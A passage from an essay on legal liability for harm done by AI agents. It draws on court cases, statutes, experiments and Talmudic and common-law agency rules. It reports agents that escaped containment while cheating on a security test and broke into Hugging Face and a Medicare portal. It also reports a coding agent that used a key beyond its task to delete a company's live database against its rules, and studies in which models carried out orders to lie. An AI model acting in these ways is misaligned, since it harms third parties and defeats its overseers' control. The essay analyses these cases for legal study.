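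In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) reports that Air Canada defended itself by calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words come from the tribunal's description of what the airline's argument amounted to. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This argument would have been weak even if a human had given the information, because a company generally answers for what its staff tell customers.

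The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own fault. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It treated the chatbot as part of the website, so it did not have to consider whether software can be an agent. The decision does not bind other courts.

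In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court treated the software's words as Google's own, so the ground for liability was attribution. Unlike the ground in Moffatt, attribution does not require a claimant to investigate how carefully the company tested its system.

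Schneier supports the ruling. He argues that an AI summary rewrites other people's material much as a journalist would, so Google is more like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it chooses to print, than a phone company, which is not responsible for what callers say. He warns that the ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it stands. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them. That figure is too high, because it assumes that every Google search produces a summary. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has a similar claim pending against Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

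Attribution is easy in these cases because the company publishes the words under its own name. The rival in the retailer's case has a harder task because a secret break-in does not look like an official statement by the research company.

### California's ban on the defence

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Comparative fault reduces a victim's damages if the victim was partly to blame.

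AB 316 covers developers, deployers and users, but it does not by itself make any of them liable. The victim still has to establish one of the four grounds against one of them. In a California court, the research company could not defend itself by saying that its agent broke in on its own initiative. But it could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, or that the rival was partly to blame for leaving a password where any visitor could find it. If someone had planted text to deceive the agent, the company could also argue that this person caused the loss.

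The forbidden defence is hard to separate from the argument about foreseeability. Suppose the company proves that its agent had completed 10,000 searches without entering anyone's private systems, and argues that no careful business would have expected a break-in. The statute allows this argument because it concerns the company's own care, but it also depends on the agent having done something that nobody planned.

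AB 316 can sensibly be read as barring a defendant from presenting the AI as an independent wrongdoer, like the man in Hart and Honoré's example who pours petrol on a dying fire. The defendant may still argue that it took reasonable care. On this reading, the law helps victims most when a company was careless and wants to blame the software's later choice. It does much less for a victim who cannot prove carelessness. Companies will also find it harder to call a break-in unforeseeable as more such incidents become public.

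Connecticut's SB 5, a narrower law that took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer there is liable for a discriminatory rejection whether a manager or a program made it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest provision on employers' liability in any US state.

### The software company as agent

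Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. He got none of them and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because the employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

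According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes her warning that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut discrimination law.

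The alleged agent in this case is Workday, a company with money, not its software. Mobley can therefore win even if the American Law Institute was right that a program is only an instrumentality. Workday would then be liable for its own conduct as an agent, which is not one of the four grounds for holding a principal liable. Employers could be liable too, because the law treats hiring decisions they delegate as their own.

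An agency relationship requires the principal to have control. Chang argues that employers keep enough control when they use Workday's software, even though they cannot see the rules it uses to rank people. They can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual decisions, even if they seldom do.

Some of these powers are weak evidence of agency, since any customer can cancel a contract. The power to override a particular rejection is stronger evidence, because it is control over the delegated task itself. Chang would not extend liability to a company that only provides a database of applicants without scoring them.

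In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of these claims is that the software picks up signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

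On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, which it says would cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer chooses and configures the features, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined the group. Applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

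These are Workday's arguments, which Lin will hear on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was in fact an agent. The dispute over groups matters a great deal because few people can afford to sue over a single rejected application.

### Harm that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI agents did more direct damage. In July, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This surprised the agents' makers, according to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026). In August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also breached other organisations during testing.

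The intrusion at Hugging Face is simpler than the retailer's case in one respect, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Hugging Face could claim that OpenAI was careless in containing its agents, a kind of claim courts have long experience with. It could also argue that OpenAI should be liable as an employer would be, since the agents broke in to carry out their assigned task, but a judge would have to extend respondeat superior to software.

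A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is itself a legal problem, because a victim who does not know about a breach cannot limit the damage or sue.

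The third incident involved an ordinary business tool, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was used by PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent ran into a problem with its login details in late April, found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the key allowed deletion and the cloud provider's system did not require confirmation.

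The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS had chosen neither the agent nor the cloud provider. They would probably complain first to PocketOS, citing their contracts or its carelessness in leaving a powerful key within the agent's reach. PocketOS might then blame its suppliers, which could reply that PocketOS had given the agent access.

After the deletion, the agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. The confession may help investigators, but it does not commit any company to pay. A company also does not accept legal liability by disclosing an incident. OpenAI does not appear to have conceded that it owes compensation to Hugging Face or the Australian government, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the three incidents.

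### Lawsuits instead of new rules

American officials responded mainly by insisting that existing law was enough. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, records later showed that it had done what people told it to do.

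Ferguson's position is close to the American Law Institute's view of programs as instrumentalities, and would attribute the software's act to whoever gave the instruction. This fits poorly with the incidents of 2026, because the agent at PocketOS broke its written rules, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been instructed to pass a security test, not to attack the company. Brinsa makes a better argument that the companies are responsible because people supplied the access that made the damage possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to reach the internet, so the complaint in that case would be that OpenAI failed to contain them. Both arguments rest on the company's own fault, so neither depends on the software having followed its instructions.

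Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests that he would not blame developers for everything. In September 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a developer should not be liable merely because customers might misuse a product that also has lawful uses. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

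In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the mood changed after the intrusion at Hugging Face. He expects companies will now need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. A subpoena gathers evidence and does not establish that a company broke the law.

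The White House also prefers liability to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether current law does this. It is unclear whether the developer of a model or the business using it should answer. The main federal hacking statute also requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted without orders. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that although agents do not act independently of their creators, both the civil and the criminal hacking laws are badly suited to reaching them.

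In June 2026 a presidential order directed the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access to data. This would cover the retailer's managers if they had ordered the break-in, but not a company whose agent broke in without anyone wanting it to.

The hacking statute has been more useful against a developer that built its agent to do the disputed act. Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site with customers' permission, alleging that the agent entered password-protected areas and disguised itself as a human visitor. A district judge thought Amazon was likely to win and issued an injunction against the agent. According to Baker McKenzie, the judge did not accept at that stage that an agent automatically inherits its user's permission to enter a website. The injunction is on hold during an appeal. If the judge's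 view survives, a user's consent will not protect a developer whose agent ignores the website owner's refusal.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is a fair description of criminal liability when nobody had the necessary intent, but it is too pessimistic about civil claims, because a victim can sue a careless company without proving that anyone intended the harm. But many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could be a serious obstacle for the rival, whose $400,000 loss was purely financial.

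Two proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. If a developer tested its model thoroughly and set reasonable limits, but the model still broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would probably lose a lawsuit under the senators' bill, which is based on fault. It could win under Trahan's, which resembles strict liability for a hazardous product.

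Both were still proposals in October 2026, and any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Stanciuc describes them as aimed at developers. A retailer or research company that gave an agent too much access would still be liable, if at all, under the general law.

### Defective software in Europe

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. Its new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive falls under the fourth ground, liability for things and hazards.

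Several of the directive's rules make it harder to blame the software's independence. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. If a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security weakness, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

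But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim. The directive would not let the rival recover its $400,000, and it would not have helped Hugging Face or PocketOS's customers.

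The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and companies bring claims based on fault. Courts could have presumed in some cases that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output, and ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

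European businesses must therefore rely on national law for losses like the rival's, and that law varies by country. In Germany, for example, an employer can avoid liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. Even if a German court treated the research company's agent as an employee, the company could use this defence, and the rival could be left without compensation.

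## Whether an AI agent's own choice should release its principal

California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own, but a legislature can bar an argument that is perfectly sound. The Talmudic rule releases a sender because the agent should have refused, and AI agents do refuse some orders. If the retailer's agent could have declined to break into the rival's computers, someone might argue that the agent's decision should release the retailer in the same way. The argument needs four premises:

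1. The agent could have refused.
2. The norm that the act broke applied to the agent.
3. The agent can answer for the breach, for example by paying the victim.
4. Releasing the principal still leaves people with enough reason to prevent such wrongs.

The premise about refusal corresponds to Rav Sama's test, and the premise about the norm corresponds to Ravina's. The Talmud is less demanding about payment, since a slave who stole on instructions owed money that he might never have. The common law would not release an employer even if the agent met the first three conditions. A well-paid surgeon can refuse, is bound by the law and can pay, yet the hospital that employs her is also liable for her mistakes.

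### Agents that could have refused

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models respond to dishonest orders. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them. They earned one cent per point reported, so the most profitable lie was to report ten sixes. The researchers gave the instructions to AI models and also paid 975 other people to follow them. In another experiment, the principals earned money by sorting numbers and told an agent how much of it to declare for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross.

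Across the two experiments, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. In the die-roll experiment, the gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for models, so the wording did not explain it.

The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now obsolete, so these rates do not describe current AI agents. The rates also depend heavily on the task. Köbis and colleagues note that leading closed models had strong but imperfect safeguards against requests such as those for advice on crime. Yet all the models except Llama obeyed 98% of the orders to lie about a die roll. A model's refusal of one kind of wrong is therefore poor evidence that it would have refused another.

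The researchers also tried to make the models refuse. They reminded them about honesty and harm in general, told them that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or banned misreporting outright. They put each of these three reminders either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the principal's message.

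So these models could have refused, in the sense that they would have if someone had added the right sentence. Many of the human agents refused without one. A deployer can add such a sentence to every task automatically, as the researchers did. If the deployer leaves it out and the agent obeys a wrongful order, the agent's ability to refuse is a reason to blame the deployer.

The fact that a developer trained an AI agent to decline certain requests doesn't prove that the agent makes no choice when it declines one. A common objection is that the refusal is really the developer's choice, just as the locksmith, not the lock, decides which keys will open a door. But other people shape our scruples too. If a choice belonged to whoever had shaped the chooser, a woman's refusal to steal would belong to her parents, and a thief's agreement to steal would belong to his.

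The objection is stronger if it is about who remains in control. Parents cannot test their adult daughter on 10,000 temptations and correct her before she goes out to work, but a developer can do something close to that with a model, and can change later versions when a fault appears. This is a good reason to let a victim sue the developer as well, but not to release the retailer, which gave the order.

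A principal can also look for an agent that will not refuse. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals saw agents' past reports of die rolls before choosing an agent. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar preference in an earlier experiment, where people choosing human agents to share out money for them tended to pick those who gave the least away. Moses Isserles held a sender liable for choosing a known offender. A company that picks a model because its safeguards are weak, or that removes the safeguards itself, is in much the same position as such a sender.

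An agent's ability to refuse matters less if the order was lawful. When the retailer asked for a forecast, its agent had no reason to decline. The wrongful choice came later, when the research company's agent found and used the password. The same was true at PocketOS, where nobody had asked the coding agent to delete anything. Under respondeat superior, an employee's freedom to choose a lawful method would not release the employer.

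### Whether the norm binds the agent

The law currently imposes no duties directly on AI agents. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that it should. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and they worry that such systems could commit crimes and torts for their principals. They also want developers to design AI agents that obey a broad set of human laws and refuse a principal's request to break one.

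The case for the proposal is strongest in government. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs subordinates' help, and some of them will refuse, leak the plan or fear prosecution. An official with obedient AI agents needs fewer people. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them public power.

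Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's central innovation is to let an AI agent bear legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. As a precedent, she points to entities in Spanish law that lack legal personality. Spain taxes some jointly owned property as such an entity, which shows that a legislature can assign duties to something that is not a person. But the co-owners are liable for the tax if the common funds don't cover it, so the precedent does not support releasing the people behind an AI agent.

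Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its MAI models that would have a similar effect on their behaviour. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that the draft ranks the code first, the policies of operators (the businesses and individuals that build products on the models) second and users' preferences third. A model must fail a task that it could complete only by meaningfully violating the code. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists cyberattacks among the red lines that neither operators nor users can override. An MAI model that followed the draft would refuse to enter the rival's system, and the retailer would have to do without the file.

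The draft is also relevant to the case in which someone planted a text to deceive the agent. Under it, web pages, files and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, so a model should not accept a stranger's page as permission to enter a computer. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft. It planned to revise the text towards the end of 2026, after a six-week consultation that began on 14 September, and to use it to guide development from 2027.

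The ranking in the draft resembles the Talmudic argument about master and student, in which an agent with conflicting instructions must obey the higher authority. But Microsoft wrote the code, and a company's code can differ from the law. A hospital may lawfully hire a security firm to attack the hospital's network and find weak points, but a model that applied the code's ban on cyberattacks literally would refuse to help. A model could also break a law that the code does not cover while fully complying with the code.

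Reliably following the law would not by itself make a model subject to it. A speed limiter keeps a lorry below the limit, but the law on speeding applies to the driver. Jewish law draws the same distinction for children. Parents train a young child to keep the commandments, and a well-taught boy of ten may keep many of them better than an adult does. He is still not obligated as an adult is, and if he does wrong on an errand, Ravina's test does not treat him as a competent agent who should have refused. An adult who ignores the commandments is still subject to them. Akiva Eiger made the same point when he held that the argument about master and student covers the defiant sinner, even though he was never going to listen.

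Training therefore cannot satisfy Ravina's test. A statute that imposed duties on AI agents perhaps could, because it would make the prohibition apply to the agent. The Tosafists would still require it to be the same prohibition, so a duty not to break into computers would not release a principal whose agent committed a libel. It is also doubtful that such a duty would mean much if the agent faced no consequences for breaking it. By contrast, the slave in the Talmud owed a debt that fell due when he was freed.

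Such duties are still worth imposing, because they would give courts a standard for judging what an agent did and give developers a reason to build agents that meet it. Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can keep agents obeying the law, because a model may behave lawfully during testing and break the law when oversight weakens. A legislature that adopted the proposal should state that the humans remain liable, or a principal could argue that the new duty had made the agent the only wrongdoer.

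As a precaution, Microsoft states in its draft that operators assume responsibility for using the models appropriately and that the chain of command does not change anyone's duties under law or contract. Microsoft calls the document a north star and does not guarantee that its models already behave as described. Hennis advises businesses to treat the draft as evidence about a supplier, not as a safeguard in itself. A research company that cited the draft to show it had been careful would still need to explain what it had done to check the model's behaviour.

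### Making the agent pay

An AI agent has no money of its own, and a court would achieve little by ordering its deletion, because the company could quickly start another copy. A Roman master who handed over a guilty slave lost a worker, but a company that handed over a copy of its agent would lose almost nothing. If the aim is to change the agent's behaviour, the developer can retrain it without threatening it.

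Reformers have therefore looked for ways to make money available to people an agent harms. The simplest is compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a missed update was to blame. A similar law for AI agents would help the rival, which could collect from the research company's insurer and leave the companies to dispute who was responsible.

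But insurance leaves liability for the breach with the principal rather than moving it to the agent. The deployer buys the policy, and if the insurer can estimate the risk, a careless deployer pays a higher premium. The scheme is a good way to organise the principal's liability if cover is available.

Insurance may be hard to get because copies of a model share the same faults. Suppose that 10,000 businesses run the same agent and each has a 1% chance each year of causing a $400,000 loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, worth $40 million, and can charge each business a little over $4,000. If they all depend on one flaw with a 1% chance of surfacing that year, the insurer will probably pay nothing, but it may face 10,000 claims worth $4 billion. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive that many claims at once. They would probably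 cap what they pay, and victims would need another source of money for the rest.

Other reformers take their model from the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let his slave manage. The slave could not own anything, so the fund legally belonged to the master, but the slave could trade with it. People who had dealt with the slave could sue the master for up to the value of the fund. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version, in which an AI agent would have a registered sum to cover its obligations. The deployer would know its maximum loss in advance, and anyone contracting with the agent could check the sum beforehand.

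The Roman rules give less support to a cap on liability than the comparison suggests. The fund covered debts from the slave's dealings, and the rule about handing him over applied to damage he did. This made sense because a merchant could find out about the fund before giving credit, but a man whose barn the slave burned had no such chance. The rival is like the barn's owner, since it never agreed to deal with the research company's agent and could not have asked about the agent's fund.

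Roman law also removed the cap in the cases that most resemble a modern deployment. A master was liable in full for a particular transaction he had authorised and, if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship, for debts within that business. The research company put its agent in charge of market research, so the shop is the closer Roman precedent for its contracts.

The size of the fund would also matter. If the agent had $50,000, the rival would recover an eighth of its loss, and the research company would have no financial reason to guard against harm above that amount. This is the problem of the agent with too few assets, made worse because the principal decides how much the agent has. A legal minimum would help, but the legislature would have to set it high enough to cover the worst harm the agent could plausibly do, and a company might then prefer ordinary insurance.

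Making the agent a legal person would not settle who pays for the harm it causes. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that a legislature would have to define what the new person could legally do, give it an estate and arrange for a human to represent it. He thinks the need for a representative weakens the case, because current systems cannot act independently in many settings. That objection is weaker now that AI agents complete long and varied tasks by themselves. The estate is the bigger problem, because victims gain only if the law requires it to hold enough money, and the deployer would still bear that cost. Dahiyat's proposal to run AI agents through companies has the same problem.

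Supporters of personhood can point to companies, which are legal persons whose shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. But an employee who commits a tort for a company remains personally liable, and a manager who orders a crime can go to prison. When an AI agent does the work, there may be no such employee. Releasing the deployer could then leave no one whom the threat of liability would influence.

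### What people do when they can hand over the choice

The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published an experiment on delegation and blame in 2012. In a group of four, one player could give everyone five points, or give himself and a partner nine each and the other two players one each. He could also let the partner choose between these splits. One of the other two players could then pay to take points away from the others. When the first player chose the unfair split himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated and the partner chose it, the punishment fell mainly on the partner. Players also delegated much more often when punishment was possible.

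Rather like the scholars who exempted the sender, the punishers blamed the person who could have chosen otherwise. The experiment also shows the drawback of that intuition, since the first players used delegation to avoid blame for a result that benefited them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites the experiment to support the idea that AI agents also let people share or outsource the moral burden of bad behaviour.

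It is less certain that machines shield their principals from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), observers seemed to judge people more leniently after a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine instead of a person. The statistical evidence was weak, since a difference at least that large would appear about 10% of the time even if the type of agent had no effect. The paper presents the result as an early step. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the principal escapes some of the blame and the machine cannot be made to pay.

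Köbis and colleagues have stronger evidence about the orders people give. In their first study, 597 people either reported the ten die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each roll, such as reporting a six when the die showed a two. Others trained it by choosing among sets of example reports, which ranged from honest to completely dishonest. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

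About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose examples and 15% among those who set the dial. A second study, with 801 people, gave very similar results among those who chose to delegate. The researchers attribute this to vague goals, which let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

This is the best evidence against releasing a principal because the agent chose the means. A retailer that wants the rival's file without asking for it can request the most accurate forecast possible and leave the method open. If the agent's free choice then released the retailer, the retailer would benefit from giving the kind of instruction that makes dishonesty easier. Actual authority would not always make the retailer liable, because the victim would have to prove what its managers hoped the agent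 would understand.

When principals in the die-roll experiment wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from machines as from people. In the tax experiment, they told machines to declare about 83% of their income and people 85%. Most AI agents now take instructions in ordinary language, so the 15% figure should not be read as a prediction about them. A person can still write a vague goal in a sentence. Also, nobody in these experiments faced a lawsuit, and the die rolls were worth only a few cents each.

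Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more in a game about preventing a shared loss when they acted through artificial agents. Choosing a plan in advance may help people keep to it when others disappoint them. But the people who delegated in that game gained when the group succeeded, whereas the rival's loss costs the retailer nothing unless a court makes the retailer pay.

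### Strict liability or fault

The case against full liability is that it may discourage useful work. Even after a business has tested its agent, limited its access and monitored its performance, the agent can cause a loss nobody foresaw. If the business must pay for every such loss, it may stop using the agent, even when the agent does more good than harm. The Pharisees worried that liability would give a resentful slave power over his master, whereas a modern deployer's problem is costs it cannot predict or do much to reduce.

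Strict liability has the same advantages for deterrence with AI deployers as with employers. But Herbosch points out that a fault rule gives victims more reason to protect themselves, because they bear whatever harm a careful deployer causes.

Herbosch separates people who choose to rely on an AI agent from those who have no choice. A client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer can decide how far to trust it. He should not be able to pass a loss caused by his own carelessness to the developer. A cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car did not choose the system and may not know it exists. Making her bear the loss would not prevent accidents, since she cannot avoid a danger she doesn't know about. Herbosch argues that strict liability for developers and deployers seems, at first sight, to fit her case. The rival resembles the cyclist, although it could have stored its password more safely.

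The strongest economic argument for a fault standard is that strict liability can make a principal give up a worthwhile AI agent when some of its benefits go to other people. Suppose a hospital gains $6,000 a month from an agent that reads scans, and patients gain another $5,000 from earlier diagnoses that the hospital cannot charge for. The agent also makes mistakes that no reasonable precaution would prevent, and these cost other patients $8,000 a month. The agent is worth using because it produces $11,000 of benefit for $8,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the hospital would lose $2,000 a month and switch it off. Under a fault rule, the hospital would keep it, and the injured patients would receive nothing.

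If the benefit to patients were only $1,000, the agent would do more harm than good. Strict liability would stop the hospital from using it, while a fault rule would not. So the better rule depends partly on how much of the benefit the deployer keeps. In medicine, much of the benefit may go to others, and a public subsidy could then keep the agent in use while the injured receive compensation. A retailer that learns its rival's prices keeps most of the benefit, and any useful effect on competition is a poor reason to make the rival pay for the break-in.

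Herbosch would not apply a fault standard to all AI. For losses to deployers themselves, he thinks strict liability for the developer is likely to be best for highly complex applications such as self-driving cars, because deployers cannot judge the risks well. He would reduce the developer's liability to the extent that the deployer was responsible, and would expect more care from better-informed deployers. This is a sensible way to divide the loss between the developer and the deployer once the victim has been paid.

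Herbosch also weakens the claim that AI agents' acts are unforeseeable. A deployer may not know what an agent will do next, but can usually foresee the general type of output from existing systems. Similarly, employers know that some of their drivers will crash, but not which ones.

Under a fault standard, the rival would also have difficulty proving that the research company was at fault. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, but the company would hold most of that evidence. Strict liability avoids much of the dispute over fault.

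Herbosch dismisses both vicarious liability and personhood for AI agents, and regards them as tools under current law. A legislature could agree and still make businesses strictly liable for harm their AI agents do in the course of assigned work. It would not have to treat the software as an employee or decide whether it had made a real choice.

The argument for strict liability is much weaker for private users. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a family holiday cannot inspect the model, rewrite its permissions in any detail or spread a $400,000 loss over thousands of customers. If the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system to find a cheaper room, she should pay if she asked it to do so or ignored a clear warning. Otherwise the hotel's claim should be against the company that supplied the agent.

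## Chains of delegation

The retailer never dealt with the software that broke into its rival's computers. It gave a task to its own AI agent, which passed it to the research company's agent, and that agent could have split the work among several more. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an AI agent can create others without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. The person in charge, who already struggles to supervise one agent working at machine speed, then has to supervise them all. Jewish law and the common law both have older rules about passing on a task, which developed around messengers who fell ill and brokers who hired other brokers.

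### When an agent may appoint another

The rabbis learned from the verses on divorce that an agent can appoint another agent (Kiddushin 41a). If a messenger carrying a bill of divorce falls ill on the road, he can hand it to someone else, and the wife is divorced when she receives it. But under the Mishnah, if the husband also asked the messenger to collect something from her, the messenger has to go himself, because the husband may not want his property in a stranger's hands. By this reasoning, a retailer that lets its agent use a confidential customer list has not agreed to let other agents see it.

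An agent also cannot pass on a task that consists only of words. Suppose a husband tells two men to write his wife a bill of divorce and give it to her. They have to write it themselves rather than instruct a scribe. Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian scholar, thought this spared the husband the embarrassment of others learning that he could not write it himself. Rava explained that the men had received only words, which an agent cannot pass on (Gittin 29a). Someone who has only heard an instruction has nothing to hand over, unlike a messenger with a finished document. For a deed of gift, which embarrasses nobody, Abaye would therefore let the men use a scribe, but Rava would not.

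Because people give AI agents little except words, on Rava's view the retailer's request for a forecast went no further than its own agent, and the research company's agent never represented the retailer. But this is a poor defence for someone who orders a wrong, because the rule restricts the power to perform legal acts, such as divorce, for another person. Jacob Lorberbaum separated that power from wrongs done at someone's request. A man who sends an order through two servants for a barn to be burned should not escape liability because he used only words.

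A chain of delegation can also fail because someone in it lacks legal capacity. In *Agents and Partners*, a part of his code, Maimonides rules that people without understanding can neither be agents nor appoint them. If AI agents belong in that category, the retailer's agent could not appoint anybody. The same chapter covers a father who sends his small son to a shop for oil. The shopkeeper gives the boy the oil and a coin in change, and the boy loses both. The shopkeeper bears the loss, because the father sent the boy only to say what he wanted. If the father had asked the shopkeeper to send the items back with the boy, the shopkeeper would owe nothing. Similarly, a business that releases money or data to a customer's AI agent would bear the risk, unless the customer had asked the business to deal with the agent.

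The rabbis also disagreed about what happens when a middle agent dies. Rav Ashi held that if the first messenger dies, every later appointment is void. His son, Mar bar Rav Ashi, called this a ruling from his father's youth (Gittin 29b). He argued that all the messengers draw their power from the husband, so they keep it until the husband dies.

Engineers face the same question when they remove an agent from a chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA, which cancels one link but lets an agent further down keep its access if another valid path of authorisation reaches it. This is a sensible compromise, because Mar bar Rav Ashi's view suits only some cases. It works for a messenger who has died, but if an attacker has taken over a middle agent, every agent it appointed is suspect, even though the principal is still alive.

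### Sub-agents and contractors

Common-law courts start from the opposite presumption, expressed in the maxim that a delegate may not delegate. A client who chose a broker for her judgement has not agreed to rely on someone else's. Courts allow delegation if the principal consents, if it is customary in the trade, or if the task is mechanical. A solicitor can have a clerk post a letter but cannot let the clerk decide whether to settle the case.

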